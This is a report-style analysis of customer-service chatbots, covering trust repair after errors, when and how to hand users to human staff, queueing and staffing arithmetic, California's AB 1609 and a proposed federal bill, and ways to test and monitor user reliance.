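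The researchers had not actually updated the AI. They had scripted its answers and added a six-second pause to make the claim of an update more convincing. Accuracy improved equally for every group, so the extra trust came from the update message. Users need to know about a real update, because their experience of the old version may no longer apply. But a company could get much the same increase in trust by announcing a trivial change.

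People in the experiment also judged answers they couldn't check partly by the ones they could. The odds that they agreed with the AI about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. This is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both. But if a company fixes only the mistakes customers can see, customers may also start to trust the other answers, which are no better than before.

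### Should repair aim for more trust?

Chen and colleagues define complete repair as a return to the level of trust before the failure. That is a poor target if people trusted the system too much before it failed. Suppose customers believe a chatbot is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time. A run of visible errors lowers their estimate to 60%. A message that restores it to 90% would look like a complete success on a questionnaire, but it would replace a 10-point underestimate with a 20-point overestimate.

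Trust repair should aim for trust that matches the chatbot's accuracy. Esterwood and Robert found that trust did not fully recover after a robot made three mistakes, which may have been appropriate if the robot was likely to make more. An apology without a fix can restore more confidence than the chatbot's accuracy justifies, and may leave the user worse off than no apology would.

When a service corrects its chatbot's mistake, it should tell the user which statement was wrong, give the right answer with a source, and explain what to do if they have already acted on the mistake. The last step matters because a correction can come too late. If Air Canada's chatbot had corrected itself after Jake Moffatt booked, Moffatt would have known the real policy but would still have paid full price, so the company would also have had to refund the difference.

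### When should a human take over?

The right destination for a handoff depends on what triggered it.

| Trigger | Where the person should go | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure | Staff who can see the account and fix the problem | Another request to rephrase |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or severe distress | A crisis service or trained staff | Ending the chat without giving a contact |
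| A possible medical emergency | Emergency services | An ordinary customer-service queue |
| A legal dispute or disputed charge | Someone with authority to record it | A promise without a case number |

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

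For repeated failure, the service has to decide how many attempts are worthwhile. Let s be the chance that one more attempt succeeds, t the time it takes, and H the total time it takes to get help from a human, including the wait. A handoff now takes H. Trying again first takes, on average:

t + (1 − s) × H

Another attempt therefore saves time if s × H is greater than t. If an attempt takes 2 minutes and human help takes 20, another attempt saves time when its chance of success is above 10%. The chance may well be that high after one long, confusing message, but probably not after three failures in a row. A service can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the customer a place in the queue while the chatbot keeps trying. The rule doesn't work in an emergency, where even a short delay can be dangerous.

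There is little evidence on when a handoff helps. Braggaar and colleagues did not analyse the messages after a handoff, so the study doesn't show how many of the 57 handoffs led to a solution. In an earlier experiment they cite, people preferred a handoff only after an unsuccessful outcome. A company could learn more by randomly assigning customers to a handoff after one failure or after two, then comparing how many in each group had their problem solved and how long it took.

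General-purpose assistants rarely have staff who can take over a conversation. If one in every 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day needed a human, staff would have to handle 40,000 conversations. At 40 conversations per worker, OpenAI would need 1,000 people a day, many with medical training. In practice, the chatbot can only refer users elsewhere. Scott Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help, but doing so could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The chatbot could instead show the emergency number and a short list of symptoms for the user to read to the operator.

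### Passing on the conversation

A handoff wastes much of the customer's effort if they have to start again. The employee who takes over needs to know what the customer wants and has already tried, what the chatbot told them, and whether a deadline is near. The chatbot's statements are especially important, because a customer who received a wrong answer may otherwise seem confused or dishonest.

An LLM can summarise a long chat in seconds, but a mistake in the summary can mislead the person who takes over. If the summary says a customer wants a refund when they want to dispute a charge, a busy agent may start the wrong process. The service can reduce this risk by keeping the full transcript available and letting the customer correct the summary before the handover. Customers may also have mentioned health or money problems that the next person doesn't need to know about, so the service should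 let them remove those details.

### Staffing, queues and human error

A handoff button is of little use without enough staff to respond quickly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a Forbes article on a survey of 594 consumers. In the survey, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but fewer than a quarter of all respondents said they would wait more than five minutes.

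Needless handoffs can lengthen the wait for everyone. Suppose a support team can handle 20 conversations an hour and customers arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the team as one fast worker, the average wait in hours is:

wait = arrivals / (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

With 16 handoffs an hour, the average wait is 16 / (20 × 4) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. With 18 an hour, the wait is 18 / (20 × 2) = 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes. The team has only 12.5% more work, but the wait more than doubles because it has so little spare capacity.

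Sorting cases by urgency protects the people whom waiting would harm most. If 2 of the 18 handoffs each hour are urgent and go to the front of the queue, they wait an average of about 3 minutes in the same model, while everyone else waits about 30. Without sorting, all cases would wait an average of 27 minutes. Sorting works only if the chatbot recognises urgency, and it can easily miss people who play down their symptoms.

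This is also a reason to keep chatbots for routine questions, which would otherwise add to the queue for human staff. *Customer service chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) notes that chatbots can handle such questions in large numbers.

Handing a customer over to an employee helps the customer only if the employee knows more than the chatbot or can do something it can't. Employees make mistakes too, and the bank customer who was twice promised a dispute but never got a case number may well have been talking to people. Research cited by Braggaar and colleagues found that customers blame the company when a chatbot lets them down but not when an employee does. A handoff may therefore protect a company's reputation even when the employee's answer is no better.

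### Is there a legal right to reach a human?

California's 15-minute rule for reaching a person, which takes effect in January 2027, applies only to large companies. Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) lists it as Chapter 733 of that year's statutes. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the US. The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) sets out these main duties:

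- The company must not present its chatbot as human.
- During business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a person.
- The company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them a specific appointment within one business day.
- It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and the total to an hour.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

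The law would not have helped everyone who complained to the CFPB. A customer with a credit card payment due today could get an appointment for tomorrow and still pay a late fee. Credit reporting companies are exempt, so the person who spent two weeks trying to reach one would gain no new right. Hospitals are also exempt for communications about care, billing and appointments. The law also doesn't require a company to pass the chatbot conversation on to its staff or to give them the authority to solve the problem.

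Legislators relaxed the bill before it passed. In March, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version with a five-minute limit as too rigid. The final law raises the limit to 15 minutes, allows appointments and excuses delays caused by emergencies or outages. Both sides had interests at stake. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a communications workers' union sponsored the bill, and the California Bankers Association was among its opponents.

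A federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would go further. Senators Jim Justice and Ruben Gallego introduced it on July 30, 2025, according to *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act* (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2025). According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, the bill would make companies disclose their use of AI and give customers a right to an immediate transfer to a human in the US. In June 2026, the California committee wrote that federal efforts had so far been unsuccessful.

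Mitchell (2025) reports in *The US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts warn the federal bill could create more problems than it solves. Services would struggle to guarantee an immediate transfer when many people call at once, as the queue example suggests. The bill also aims to keep jobs in the US, but an agent's location is a poor guide to whether they can solve a customer's problem.

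### Stating limits and testing with real users

A service can prevent some failures by making its chatbot's limits clear from the start. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Others are to make errors easy to correct, to limit what the system does when the user's goal is unclear, and to tell users about changes.

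Telling users a chatbot's specific limits is more useful than giving a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A bank's chat window could show a message that the chatbot can explain how disputes work but can't open one, with the dispute form next to it. The customer then knows that using the chat doesn't pause a legal deadline.

A service should test its chatbot with the people who will use it, because the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. A bank, for example, could give testers a problem to solve, such as an unknown charge, without telling them what to type. Testers should include people with limited English and people who rarely use apps. The service should record whether they reach the right result, and plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers to see whether they notice. A comparison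 group using the existing phone line would show whether the chatbot is an improvement.

### Monitoring what users do

Satisfaction scores collected after release can hide both kinds of failure. A customer who gets a confident wrong answer may give it five stars, and one who gives up may not answer the survey. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST listed over-reliance, automation bias and aversion to algorithms among the risks of generative AI, so companies that follow its guidance have reason to check for under-reliance too.

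Some companies count a chatbot conversation as a success if it ends without a human getting involved. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations end that way, for a reported success rate of 70%. If follow-up calls show that 200 of those customers gave up and another 100 acted on a wrong answer, the chatbot helped only 400 customers, or 40%.

A company can measure reliance by having experts check a random sample of answers and then looking at what customers did next. The share of customers who acted on wrong answers indicates over-reliance, and the share who ignored right ones indicates under-reliance. Both figures are approximate because customers may have other reasons for what they do, but changes over time can still reveal a problem.

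Companies that run their own chatbots have an advantage here, because their records often show the outcome. An airline could look for customers who asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, bought a full-price ticket and were later refused a refund. If several had received the same wrong answer, the airline could correct the chatbot and refund them all, including those who never complained.
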